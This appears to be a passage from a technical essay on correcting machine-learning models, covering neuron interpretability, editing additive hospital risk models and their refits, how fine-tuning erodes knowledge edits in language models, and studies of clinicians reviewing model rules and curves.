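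Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Media Monitor* reports two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

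A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers more direct tests. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's output with values predicted from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Some neurons had several distinct meanings.

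Two weeks later, Anthropic published similar results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, a neuron can still contribute to unrelated concepts in different texts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single clear function, but switching it off to change what the model writes about the software may also change its answer about the Bible.

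These findings conflict less with SHIFT's failure on neurons than they seem to, because Marks and colleagues used the word "neuron" more broadly. They counted any single number in the vectors that layers produce and pass on as a neuron, while the 2026 studies look at the hidden units inside feed-forward layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few of those hidden units as autoencoder features.

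"Few" can still mean thousands of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by only 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. By comparison, the pneumonia model has 46 shape functions and 10 interaction terms. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an expert would have to rely on a program to choose which ones to read. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

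### What a shape function still does better

A shape function's label comes from a column in the data and applies to every case, whereas the label on a feature or neuron is someone's summary of the examples that activate it most. An accuracy of 95% against random text doesn't show how accurate that label is on near misses. Some of the network has no label. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography test with autoencoders trained for a narrower subject and found relevant features that the general ones had left in ε. A complete set of labels for a large model may be a long way off. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved away from fully decomposing models into readable parts, mainly because more immediate safety work needs its attention.

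The effect of an edit is also harder to calculate. Setting a feature to zero subtracts exactly fᵢ(x)vᵢ from one vector, but later layers transform the result nonlinearly. Suppose two features, a and b, both indicate that a biography is about a woman, and a later unit computes min(1, a + b). When both are 1, removing either leaves the unit at 1, and removing both brings it to 0. A method that tests one feature at a time would rate both as having no effect and might never show them to the person. In an additive model, each would have its own visible contribution.

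The hardest part of editing a concept is showing that it isn't also stored elsewhere. After SHIFT, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it had nearly stopped using gender for this task. The underlying language model may still represent gender in other features. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. In an additive model, an effect can also survive in the curve of a correlated input, but the editor can inspect every curve.

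The best evidence that SHIFT worked came from biographies of female professors and male nurses, which someone who needs SHIFT doesn't have. But checking whether it worked takes far fewer of these biographies than retraining does, and about thirty would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 24% from one of 85%.

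## Keeping a correction in place

An edit to an additive model lasts until the model is refit. InterpretML reads the model's tables of scores when it makes a prediction but doesn't change them, so if a physician sets the asthma score to +0.2, it will still be +0.2 years later. Refitting replaces every table. If asthmatics in the new records still got intensive care, their score will drop below zero again.

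The faulty curve may also come back in a slightly different form. In *Main factor identifiers*, a question on InterpretML's GitHub page, lukedex (2021) wrote that they had never managed to reproduce a model perfectly, even from the same data. InterpretML also changed its default training procedure in a February 2024 software update, and its documentation warns that this may change the curves.

### Replaying the edits

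The simplest remedy is to refit the model freely and then make the same edits again. GAM Changer's saved history shows which edits to repeat, but each entry is a snapshot of the whole old model, and its curve for age may not suit the new model's other curves. The editor should therefore repeat the operation instead of copying its result.

By default, InterpretML picks boundaries that put about the same number of cases in each bin, so the boundaries move when the records change. To keep an edit in place, a programmer can read the old boundaries from `bins_` and give them to the new model as fixed cut points, or record the edit in the input's own units, such as degrees.

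The editor also has to decide whether to record the size of the change or the corrected value. Suppose the model learned −0.4 for asthma and the physician raised it to +0.2. The note could read "add 0.6" or "set to 0.2". If refitting gives −0.5, the first instruction changes it to +0.1 and the second to +0.2. The second is better if the physician had a particular value in mind.

Even a fixed score can have a different effect after a refit, because each term averages zero over the training data. If 10% of patients have asthma, patients without it score about +0.04. An asthma score fixed at +0.2 is then 0.16 higher, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.17. Suppose asthmatics make up 30% of the new records and the learned gap between the two groups stays the same. The refit gives patients without asthma about +0.13, so the same asthma score multiplies the odds by only 1.07. It is safer to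 record the intended gap of 0.16 between the two groups' scores than the asthma score alone.

Other edits depend on the shape of the curve. The physician who edited the sepsis model gave very low blood pressures a score of 0.38, copied from a neighbouring bin. After a refit, copying the neighbour's new score makes more sense than reusing 0.38. The odd peak at 96°F might not reappear with more records, and drawing a straight line there would then only remove detail. Someone should therefore look at each refitted curve before reapplying an edit.

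### Refitting around a fixed term

A developer can instead keep the edited term fixed and refit everything else. A user, lukedex, wanted a model to rely first on one input known to be important. InterpretML's developers suggested training a model on that input alone, subtracting its predictions from the outcomes and training a second model on the remainder. Another user wanted to correct the curves of a yes/no prediction model and then retrain only the interaction terms, and asked whether this method would work. Jay Wang, who was then developing GAM Changer, replied that it would be harder. A log-odds score can't simply be subtracted from an outcome of 0 or 1.

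InterpretML's training function now accepts a starting score for each record, called `init_score`. A programmer can set this to each patient's edited asthma score, leave asthma out of the new model and train the other terms. Every later prediction must also start from the patient's edited asthma score. The programmer must also exclude interaction terms that use asthma, because a term for age and asthma could relearn the whole effect.

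Correlated inputs are harder to deal with. With asthma fixed at the expert's value, the model predicts too many deaths among the asthmatics in the records. Training reduces this error by changing related terms that are not fixed.

The invented inhaler example shows how large the effect can be. The inhaler coefficient b was 0.5, the asthma coefficient a was −1, and the slope d of asthma on inhalers was 0.6. If the developer fixes asthma at a′, the outcome still contains an unexplained effect of (a − a′)x₂. The refit treats this like the effect of a dropped input, so the new inhaler coefficient is

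b′ = b + (a − a′)d

For a′ = 0.2, this gives 0.5 − 1.2 × 0.6 = −0.22.

| Model | Inhaler coefficient | Asthma coefficient | Patient with both, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Free refit, then asthma set to 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Asthma fixed at 0, rest refitted | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Asthma fixed at 0.2, rest refitted | −0.22 | 0.2 | −0.02 |

In the last row, the asthma bar is exactly as the physician drew it, yet a patient with asthma and an inhaler gets almost the same prediction as a patient with neither. The model now predicts that patients with an inhaler but no asthma are less ill than they are, although the edit had nothing to do with them. The larger the correction, the more the inhaler coefficient offsets it.

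The formula also shows that fixing a term does little harm when the edit is small or the input isn't closely related to any other. Smoothing out a random bump is usually a small edit.

A constraint imposed during fitting applies at every refit, but correlated inputs can absorb the effect here too. InterpretML's constraints are also too coarse to flatten the curve below a certain blood pressure, keep a U shape for temperature, or give asthma a particular value. For a treatment effect, the safest of these remedies is to refit without constraints and then reapply the edit.

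### Edits that outlive their reasons

Suppose the hospital stops sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Refitting the model on the new records might give an asthma score of +0.1. If a script adds the usual 0.6, the score becomes +0.7, which roughly doubles the predicted odds of death. Setting the score to +0.2 instead distorts the prediction less, but it still replaces newer evidence with an older guess. The physician may have reason to keep some correction, though, because the new records can't show how asthmatics would do at home.

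A refit that mixes records from before and after the change is harder to interpret, because the learned score will probably fall between −0.4 and +0.1 and could look like a weaker version of the old fault. Fitting the two periods separately would reveal the change if each contains enough asthmatics.

An edit can also become outdated without a refit. The sepsis team thought very low blood pressure readings were most likely errors. If the hospital bought better monitors, the remaining low readings would mostly come from very sick children, and a score of 0.38 could be too low.

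It helps to keep a record with each edit of the suspected cause, the score the model had learned, and the change in practice that would make the edit unnecessary. At the next refit, the editor can compare the new learned score with the old one before reapplying the edit. A large difference is a reason to check what has changed in the hospital or its records.

### Fine-tuning an edited language model

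Developers often fine-tune an edited language model for new tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the edits survive this. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned the models on other tasks, mostly common-sense questions, and retested the edits. They tested 254 configurations across different models and datasets.

The experiments used three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights, trains small matrices, and adds their product to the frozen weights. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

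The table shows the success rate of 1,000 zsRE edits.

| | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-J**, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| **GPT2-XL**, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| **Llama 2**, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
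| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

On Llama 2, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA and to 24.36% after full fine-tuning. AlphaEdit generally lost more than MEMIT, which fits the suggestion that fine-tuning easily overwrites the little-used directions where AlphaEdit stores its edits. But AlphaEdit started much higher than MEMIT on Llama 2, so it still had slightly more working edits after LoRA.

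GPT-J kept almost all of its edits under full fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its larger feed-forward matrices, 16,384 by 4,096, make its edits more robust. But MEMIT's edits also survived full fine-tuning in GPT2-XL, whose matrices are only 6,400 by 1,600, which counts against this explanation. Fine-tuning may instead have changed GPT-J less. When the researchers measured how far the hidden vectors moved, the gap between fine-tuned and other versions was clearer in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 than in GPT-J.

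On GPT2-XL, MEMIT's success rose by 3.37 points after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gains to conflicts between edits made together. One edited model gave "United States" as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, then gave the intended answer, "English", after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think that another edit had made "English" less likely and that fine-tuning removed that edit.

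Their general explanation is that fine-tuning moves the hidden vectors much further than editing does, and in a nearly unrelated direction. The edits that survived fine-tuning had moved the vectors further than those that did not. A stronger edit might therefore last longer, but it could also disturb more of the model's other answers.

### Counting the lost edits

Cheng and colleagues also report an edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning, because edits that start working after fine-tuning can offset lost ones in the overall success rate. The highest ratio is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the success rate, which fell from 89.81% to 49.97%. If each edit either works or fails, at least 44% of the working edits must have failed.

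Partial credit for longer answers could explain the mismatch on zsRE, but CounterFact gives no partial credit. On CounterFact, 22% of GPT-J's successful MEMIT edits supposedly failed after LoRA, yet the success rate fell by less than 5 points from 99.1%. Only 0.9% of edits had failed before LoRA, too few for new successes to offset that many failures. The ratio must use a different definition of success, so the success rates are safer to rely on.

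### Which facts survive, and what replaces them

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 ordinary facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. They removed text related to either set of facts from the fine-tuning data. The model retained about 80% of the ordinary facts both before and after fine-tuning, but it generally lost more of the edited ones. A high initial probability did not prevent this loss. Right after a ROME edit, the new answer had an average probability above 99%, far higher than the answers to ordinary facts.

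When fine-tuning erases a correction, the model doesn't necessarily return to its old answer. Wen and Zhang edited a model to name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, which gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. After two rounds of fine-tuning, the most likely answers were Intel (24.7%) and Nokia (14.7%). In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit changed the answer from Paris to Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model answered London. If someone had corrected a drug recommendation, the model might end up recommending a third drug that was never in the training data or the correction, and a test that checks only for the old drug would miss the error.

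How well edits survive fine-tuning also depends on the fine-tuning data. After 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, edit success was 89.9% following DoRA fine-tuning on common-sense questions, but 75.6% when the data came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require many facts.

### Does freezing the edited layers help?

Wen and Zhang found that edited facts lasted as well as ordinary ones when they edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth. When they fine-tuned five neighbouring layers at a time, the edits were damaged most if the edited layer was in the middle of the group. However, a partly frozen model needs more training to learn a new task, and many edits could occupy many layers.

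Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for AlphaEdit on Llama 2. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, success was 90.55% when they fine-tuned all layers and 60.30% when they fine-tuned only the unedited ones. With 100 edits, the figures were 98% and 72%.

However, the two all-layer figures may belong to another model. They are identical to the figures for GPT2-XL with DoRA in the study's main results. In those results, Llama 2 with LoRA or DoRA scores only 61% to 66% after 100 edits and 52% to 57% after 1,000. Compared with these Llama 2 figures, freezing the edited layers preserved slightly more edits, as Wen and Zhang found. Freezing is worth trying, but the developer should test the corrections afterwards.

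Fine-tuning first and editing last is simpler, when the schedule allows. Otherwise, the developer can keep a list of corrections, test all of them after each round of fine-tuning and reapply any that fail. With LoRA, it also makes sense to store the edited model and the added matrices separately, because removing the matrices restores the edited model exactly.

### When one edit follows another

Even if nobody fine-tunes the model, later edits can damage earlier ones because their keys overlap. Edits also accumulate and can eventually damage the model's general ability. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, by Liu and colleagues, cites 2024 studies of these effects. Gupta and colleagues described gradual and then catastrophic forgetting, and Gu and colleagues found that editing harmed general abilities.

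*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how to recognise overwriting by comparing how well a small vision-language model does on the earliest and latest quarters of a series of edits. With methods that changed the original weights, the model did considerably better on the latest edits, a sign that it had lost earlier ones. With WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory, it did equally badly on both, so the edits were probably interfering with each other. Accuracy had already dropped sharply by 50 edits. But several of these methods fine-tuned on edits in sequence, which Yang, Tang and colleagues had shown to be a poor way to fine-tune.

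Researchers have since tested much longer series of edits. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), Llama 3 received 15,000 edits in batches of 100. Qwen2.5 received only 5,000 because, with more edits, every method left it performing worse than the unedited model. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) tested 4,000 edits and reports that its method preserved general abilities, which fluctuated and declined with older methods.

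*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tested editing methods on all 20,877 CounterFact edits. With older methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, scores on language tests fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. With the new method, most scores stayed stable through all the edits, though one declined noticeably. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that several methods remained effective over 10,000 edits to GPT-J and Llama 3 once they included its protection for earlier edits.

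The difficulty of these tests depends on how many times the weights change as well as on the number of facts. Making 15,000 edits in batches of 100 changes the weights 150 times, while Liu and colleagues changed them 10,000 times by making 10,000 edits one at a time. In their test on Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. Cleaning up each change afterwards postponed the failure by only a few hundred edits.

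The paper's own method, which aims to match the result of a single calculation for all the facts so far, did much better. The table gives its results on Qwen3-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Dataset and number of edits | New fact | Rephrased | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| CounterFact, 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
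| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |
| zsRE, 1,000 | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| zsRE, 10,000 | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% | 70.5% |

The model retained the edits and its general knowledge well, but locality on CounterFact was already poor after 1,000 edits. By the end of editing, more than 90% of the predictions that should have stayed the same had changed. Someone who corrected 1,000 drug recommendations this way might keep nearly all the corrections and still damage the model's answers about similar drugs.

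The weights also kept growing, but more and more slowly. In the first edited layer, their overall size rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000. The theory sets an upper limit on this growth, but the experiment doesn't show it levelling off completely.

### Correcting the same fact twice

A long series of edits will sometimes include a second correction to the same fact, for example when a company replaces its chief executive again. Calculating all the edits together creates a problem here. If both edits have the same key k but different values v₁ and v₂, the part of the objective that concerns them is

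‖Wk − v₁‖² + ‖Wk − v₂‖²

This is smallest when Wk is halfway between v₁ and v₂, so the outdated correction counts as much as the current one. The developer should therefore remove the first correction from the running sums before adding the second. That requires a record of each edit's key and value as well as the current weights.

Keeping corrections as text avoids this difficulty because someone can replace the old entry. In sequential editing tests on CounterFact, Jung and colleagues found that LightEdit, which stores corrections as text, gave the new fact 99.7% of the time with a locality of 97.8%, compared with 71.4% and 53.3% for AlphaEdit. Fine-tuning the model can't overwrite the stored text, though it could change how the model uses that text.

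### Edited models in real use

Tests on stored records and question sets can't show whether a correction helps once people rely on the model. One data scientist interviewed by Wang and colleagues said that smoothing small bumps and making curves monotone had improved accuracy in deployment. This account is encouraging, but it includes no figures and concerns general tidying more than correcting a treatment effect.

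The hospital study that Wang and colleagues planned for the edited sepsis model would be more informative. They argue that an edit matters in such a setting if it changes the prediction for even one patient. Their 2022 paper describes the study as future work, so it gives the physician's reasons for the sepsis edits but doesn't report what happened to patients.

A study of this kind has to account for the fact that the model predicts whether doctors treated a child for sepsis. If the edited model gives a child a high risk and the doctor starts treatment because of the warning, the prediction counts as correct whether or not the child had sepsis. A later refit on these records could relearn the physician's edit, which would make the edit seem to have been right.

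The hospital could avoid this at first by running the original and edited models in the background without showing doctors the results. It could then compare the two models on the children for whom their predictions differ, using an outcome that depends less on the doctor's decision, such as a laboratory-confirmed infection. There may be few such children, so the comparison could take a long time. Once doctors see the warnings, the hospital should at least record which model version was in use and whether a warning came before the treatment.

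## Judging whether the expert's edit is right

An edit can be judged by whether the model agrees better with what experts know, whether it predicts held-out records better, and whether people who act on it get better outcomes. These standards can conflict. The edits to the earthquake model brought it into line with engineering knowledge, but they corrected the predictions at 56 test sites and made them wrong at 109. Removing the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model should make it slightly less accurate on the hospital's records but could save lives.

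An edit can also agree with expert knowledge and still lead to worse outcomes. A physician may be right that very low blood pressure is dangerous, but if the edited sepsis model sets off so many alarms that nurses stop responding, children are worse off. Even when every outcome is known, someone still has to decide whether the benefits justify the burdens. Suppose an edit moves 100 pneumonia patients from home treatment to hospital and saves four lives, or one for every 25 admissions. Most people would probably accept this, unless the beds came from patients who needed them more.

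### Why held-out records cannot settle the matter

Held-out records usually come from the same source as the training records and contain the same faults. Suppose a share r of a group of patients died and a model gives each of them a predicted risk of p. Their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

The term r(1 − r) is the same for every model, while (p − r)² is zero when p equals r and grows as p moves away from r. An edit that moves a prediction away from the recorded death rate therefore worsens the score, whatever the reason for the edit.

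Suppose 8% of asthmatics and 8% of diabetics died. The asthmatics got special care, and 20% of them would have died at home. For the diabetics, hospital care made no difference. One expert raises the asthmatics' predicted risk to 20%, which is right for deciding whom to admit. Another expert mistakenly raises the diabetics' risk to 20%. Each edit worsens its group's score by (0.20 − 0.08)² = 0.0144, so we can't use the test to tell the good edit from the bad one.

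Records from another hospital can help only if they don't contain the same fault, for example because that hospital gives asthmatics no special care.

### Clinicians' judgement against the records

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) compared clinicians' judgement with a model's and then tested the result on both kinds of data. They used 24,508 cases from a Boston hospital's intensive care units to predict which patients would die there. Their program trained many small decision trees, turned the branches into yes/no rules and kept the 126 most useful. A rule might pick out patients over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score, which measures how responsive a patient is.

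Fifteen clinicians rated whether the patients who fit each rule had a higher or lower risk of death than the average patient. They weren't shown how many had died, and took about 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and by the actual death rates. The two rankings broadly agreed, so the researchers looked into the rules where the rankings differed most.

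| Clinicians compared with the records | Explanation | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rated some patients with very low coma scores as riskier | The database gave the lowest score to patients with a breathing tube, whose responses nobody could assess | Data |
| Rated patients with good oxygen values as safer | The records did not include who had a breathing tube, and the researchers had filled missing values with the average | Data |
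| Rated stable patients over 80 as riskier | The researchers found no fault in the data | Clinicians |
| Rated patients with high blood urea nitrogen or bilirubin as safer | Earlier research links both to higher mortality | Clinicians |

The coma scores show how much such a fault can matter. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a breathing tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. For the oxygen values, which are the P/F ratios discussed earlier, 4.6% of patients with a ratio above about 337 and no breathing tube died, compared with 13% of those with a tube. The model was using the ratio partly as a sign of whether a patient had a tube, while the clinicians were judging what the ratio means for the lungs.

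The clinicians may also have been less wrong about old age than they appear in the table. Doctors decide which very old patients to admit to intensive care, and if they choose those most likely to recover, old age will look safer in the records than it is. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate a rule, but someone still has to find out whether it came from an error by the expert or a problem in the data.

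### Turning disagreement into a better model

Gennatas and colleagues then refitted the model with less weight on disputed rules. If cₖ is the weight of rule k, Dₖ the difference between its two ranks, and SDₖ the spread of the clinicians' ratings, one version of the method is to

minimise prediction error + λ Σ (|Dₖ| / SDₖ) |cₖ|

The number λ sets how much the clinicians' judgment influences the model. A rule with a rank difference of 40 and a spread of 0.5 gets a penalty factor of 80. If the clinicians had disagreed more among themselves, with a spread of 1, the factor would be 40. The penalty can only weaken or remove a rule, so, like SHIFT, it couldn't supply the right score for asthma.

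In a simpler version, the researchers dropped the most disputed rules. This made predictions worse on held-out records from the original database. But the database's maintainers had since recoded some variables and added patients treated from 2008 to 2012. On the updated database, dropping these rules improved predictions for both the original patients and the new ones. Dropping more rules, until only the 53 least disputed remained, lowered accuracy again.

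The researchers point out that a developer who chose λ by testing on held-out records from the same source would set it to zero if there were enough data. The clinicians' ratings would then have no effect, although they helped when the data changed. The ratings' advantage also disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the model on the newer version of the database, which suggests that the advantage came from the change in the data. All the patients came from one hospital, and the outcome was still death under the care they received. The test could therefore reveal a coding error, but not a treatment effect that persisted in the new records.

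Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, tested the method on data from a second hospital. Their model predicts whether doctors can successfully take a child off a ventilator 12 hours later. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules. On held-out patients from the first hospital, AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814, which could be chance. At the second hospital, it rose from 0.791 to 0.799. This small gain is probably slightly overstated because it comes from the best of several versions the researchers tried.

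The clinicians helped, for example, with a rule covering children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. None of these cases in the training data succeeded, so the model ranked the group lowest. The clinicians ranked it near the top, 43rd of 46 counting up from the lowest. The group's success rate was 20% in the held-out records and 40% at the second hospital.

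Other groups have similarly used clinicians to screen rules. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes a warning system for which clinicians select among 389 learned rules before the developers retrain the model. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, medical experts reviewed only seven rules and considered six reasonable and useful, although they found some slightly too general.

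### Inspecting every curve in a hospital model

Someone who edits an EBM sees the learned curve before judging it, unlike the clinicians who rated rules without seeing the death rates. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, used an EBM to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The data covered 15,589 stays at a German university hospital, 5.7% of which were followed by one of these outcomes. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours inspecting all 80 shape functions and five interaction terms, or about three minutes per item.

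The physicians agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem to look for, and found no cases of one, unfair differences in care. They saw problems in 33 of the 85 terms and removed 18. Ten of those were impossible to interpret, six reflected quirks of the data, and six contradicted medical knowledge (some terms had more than one problem). Five of the curves they removed used a test of how quickly blood clots. The physicians noticed from the distribution of the test's values that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, so what the model had learned from older records no longer applied.

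The table shows the model's performance on held-out data from the end of the study period. PR-AUC summarises precision at every level of recall, and random guessing would score about 0.06.

| Model | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 shape functions | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same with five interaction terms | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| After inspection, 67 shape functions | 0.119 | 0.680 |

Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that inspection improved performance on the held-out data, and it did compared with the 85-term model. But the five interaction terms had made that model worse than the 80 shape functions alone, and the team removed all five. From that 80-function baseline, removing 13 functions lowered PR-AUC by 0.011 and left AUC practically unchanged. These differences are smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between models trained on different splits of the data, so the inspection neither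 clearly improved nor clearly harmed the predictions.

Some reasons for removing terms deserve more confidence than others. The hospital can verify that the clotting test changed. But a curve that nobody can interpret may still be right, and removing it loses whatever it contributes. The physicians may accept that loss to get a model they can supervise, but that is a different reason from correcting an error.

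The team also found it hard to decide which terms to remove, because most curves had something odd about them. They removed a term only if the problem was clear and affected many patients, and they expected that other reviewers would often decide differently. They noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust that the program had found something useful.

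### Seven opinions about one curve

The data scientists who edited a loan model for Wang and colleagues disagreed even about a simple curve. The model's predicted chance of repayment rose as debt payments increased from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level up to 8%, and then fell.

One participant kept the rise but smoothed out small bumps, which they attributed to overfitting. Another didn't want to change it without asking finance experts. A third flattened it, reasoning that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would reflect an applicant's inexperience with borrowing. That would be a good argument if the model were retrained, since training could shift some of the effect to those inputs. But changing only the debt curve leaves the curve for open accounts unchanged, so part of the effect is lost. The argument from the participant who flattened the curve for reasons of fairness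 doesn't depend on how the model is trained.

A reviewer who saw only the flattened curve couldn't tell which of these reasons the expert had for flattening it. The reason matters because new loan data could disprove the claim about open accounts without affecting the fairness argument.

### Misread plots

Some experts may also miss a fault that is plainly visible in a curve. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Six used InterpretML's additive model, and five used SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributes to another model's predictions. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at exactly 38.

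Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as questioning it. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of six issues but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less likely to consider it ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it ready. Those who used the additive model read its plots more accurately than those who used SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were rearranged.

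These were data scientists judging incomes, so the study doesn't show how often a physician would miss a strange curve in a medical model. Physicians know their subject better but usually have less practice with such plots. Rules may be easier to read. *AIMEE* (2023) tested a tool for editing models through rules in two studies with 23 participants in total, and reports that the participants interpreted the rules correctly.

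### Choices that look sensible one at a time

An editor can also understand a pattern correctly and still be wrong to change it. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. Reversing the word's effect would make the model fit common sense better but predict less accurately.

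Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied such choices in models that classify a text as positive or negative. They first asked 100 online workers whether to keep or remove particular words and phrases. The effect on the model's score influenced the workers' decisions, but their knowledge of the words mattered more.

In a second experiment, 25 machine-learning practitioners added and removed words and phrases to improve a model. They saw its score on one set of texts after every change, while the researchers kept a separate set for the final test. On average, the practitioners failed to improve the model. Even those who ended up with a better one saw its performance go up and down. Simulations with other datasets, training programs and amounts of data gave the same overall result. Changes helped in a few cases where the model was initially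 poor, but it stayed worse than unedited models.

One danger is that people keep edits that score well by chance. Suppose an editor tries 20 useless edits, each of which changes 50 of 1,000 predictions and is as likely to correct a prediction as to spoil it. Each edit will typically raise or lower accuracy by about √50 / 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points. The best of the 20 will appear to improve accuracy by about 1.3 points, but that gain will vanish on new records.

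Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion to choosing words for this one task. Their participants had no special knowledge that was missing from the data, whereas the physicians knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. This makes the study better evidence against smoothing bumps by trial and error than against correcting a known treatment effect.

Experts who adjust statistical forecasts show a similar pattern. A 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy, and raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it. People probably made many of the large changes because they had information the program lacked, such as a planned promotion. Unlike a sales forecaster, who soon learns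 how much the company sold, the physician who raises the risk estimate for asthmatics never learns what would have happened to the admitted patients if they had stayed home.

### Edits that follow a guideline

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, measured how accuracy changes when people rewrite a model's rules. They recruited 43 people from a university, mostly students, for tasks on incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers split each dataset into two parts with different patterns. They trained the model on one part and derived a guideline for the participants from the other, so the guideline stood in for expert knowledge the model lacked.

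One of the three groups could only read the model's decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions. Another could edit the tree by hand and see its accuracy. The third used CoExplain, a program that converts a person's tree into an equivalent neural network, trains it further, and turns the result back into a tree. The person can limit how far the program departs from the original questions and cut-offs.

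| Average over the three tasks | Unedited | Edited by hand | Edited with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to match the guideline's tree | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |

Editing by hand lowered accuracy by 19 points on the original data and raised it by 22 points on the guideline's data. Whether the edits improve the model for a hospital depends on whether its future patients are more like those behind the guideline or those in the original data. The gain is less certain than the loss, because the overall difference between the three groups on the guideline's data was not statistically significant.

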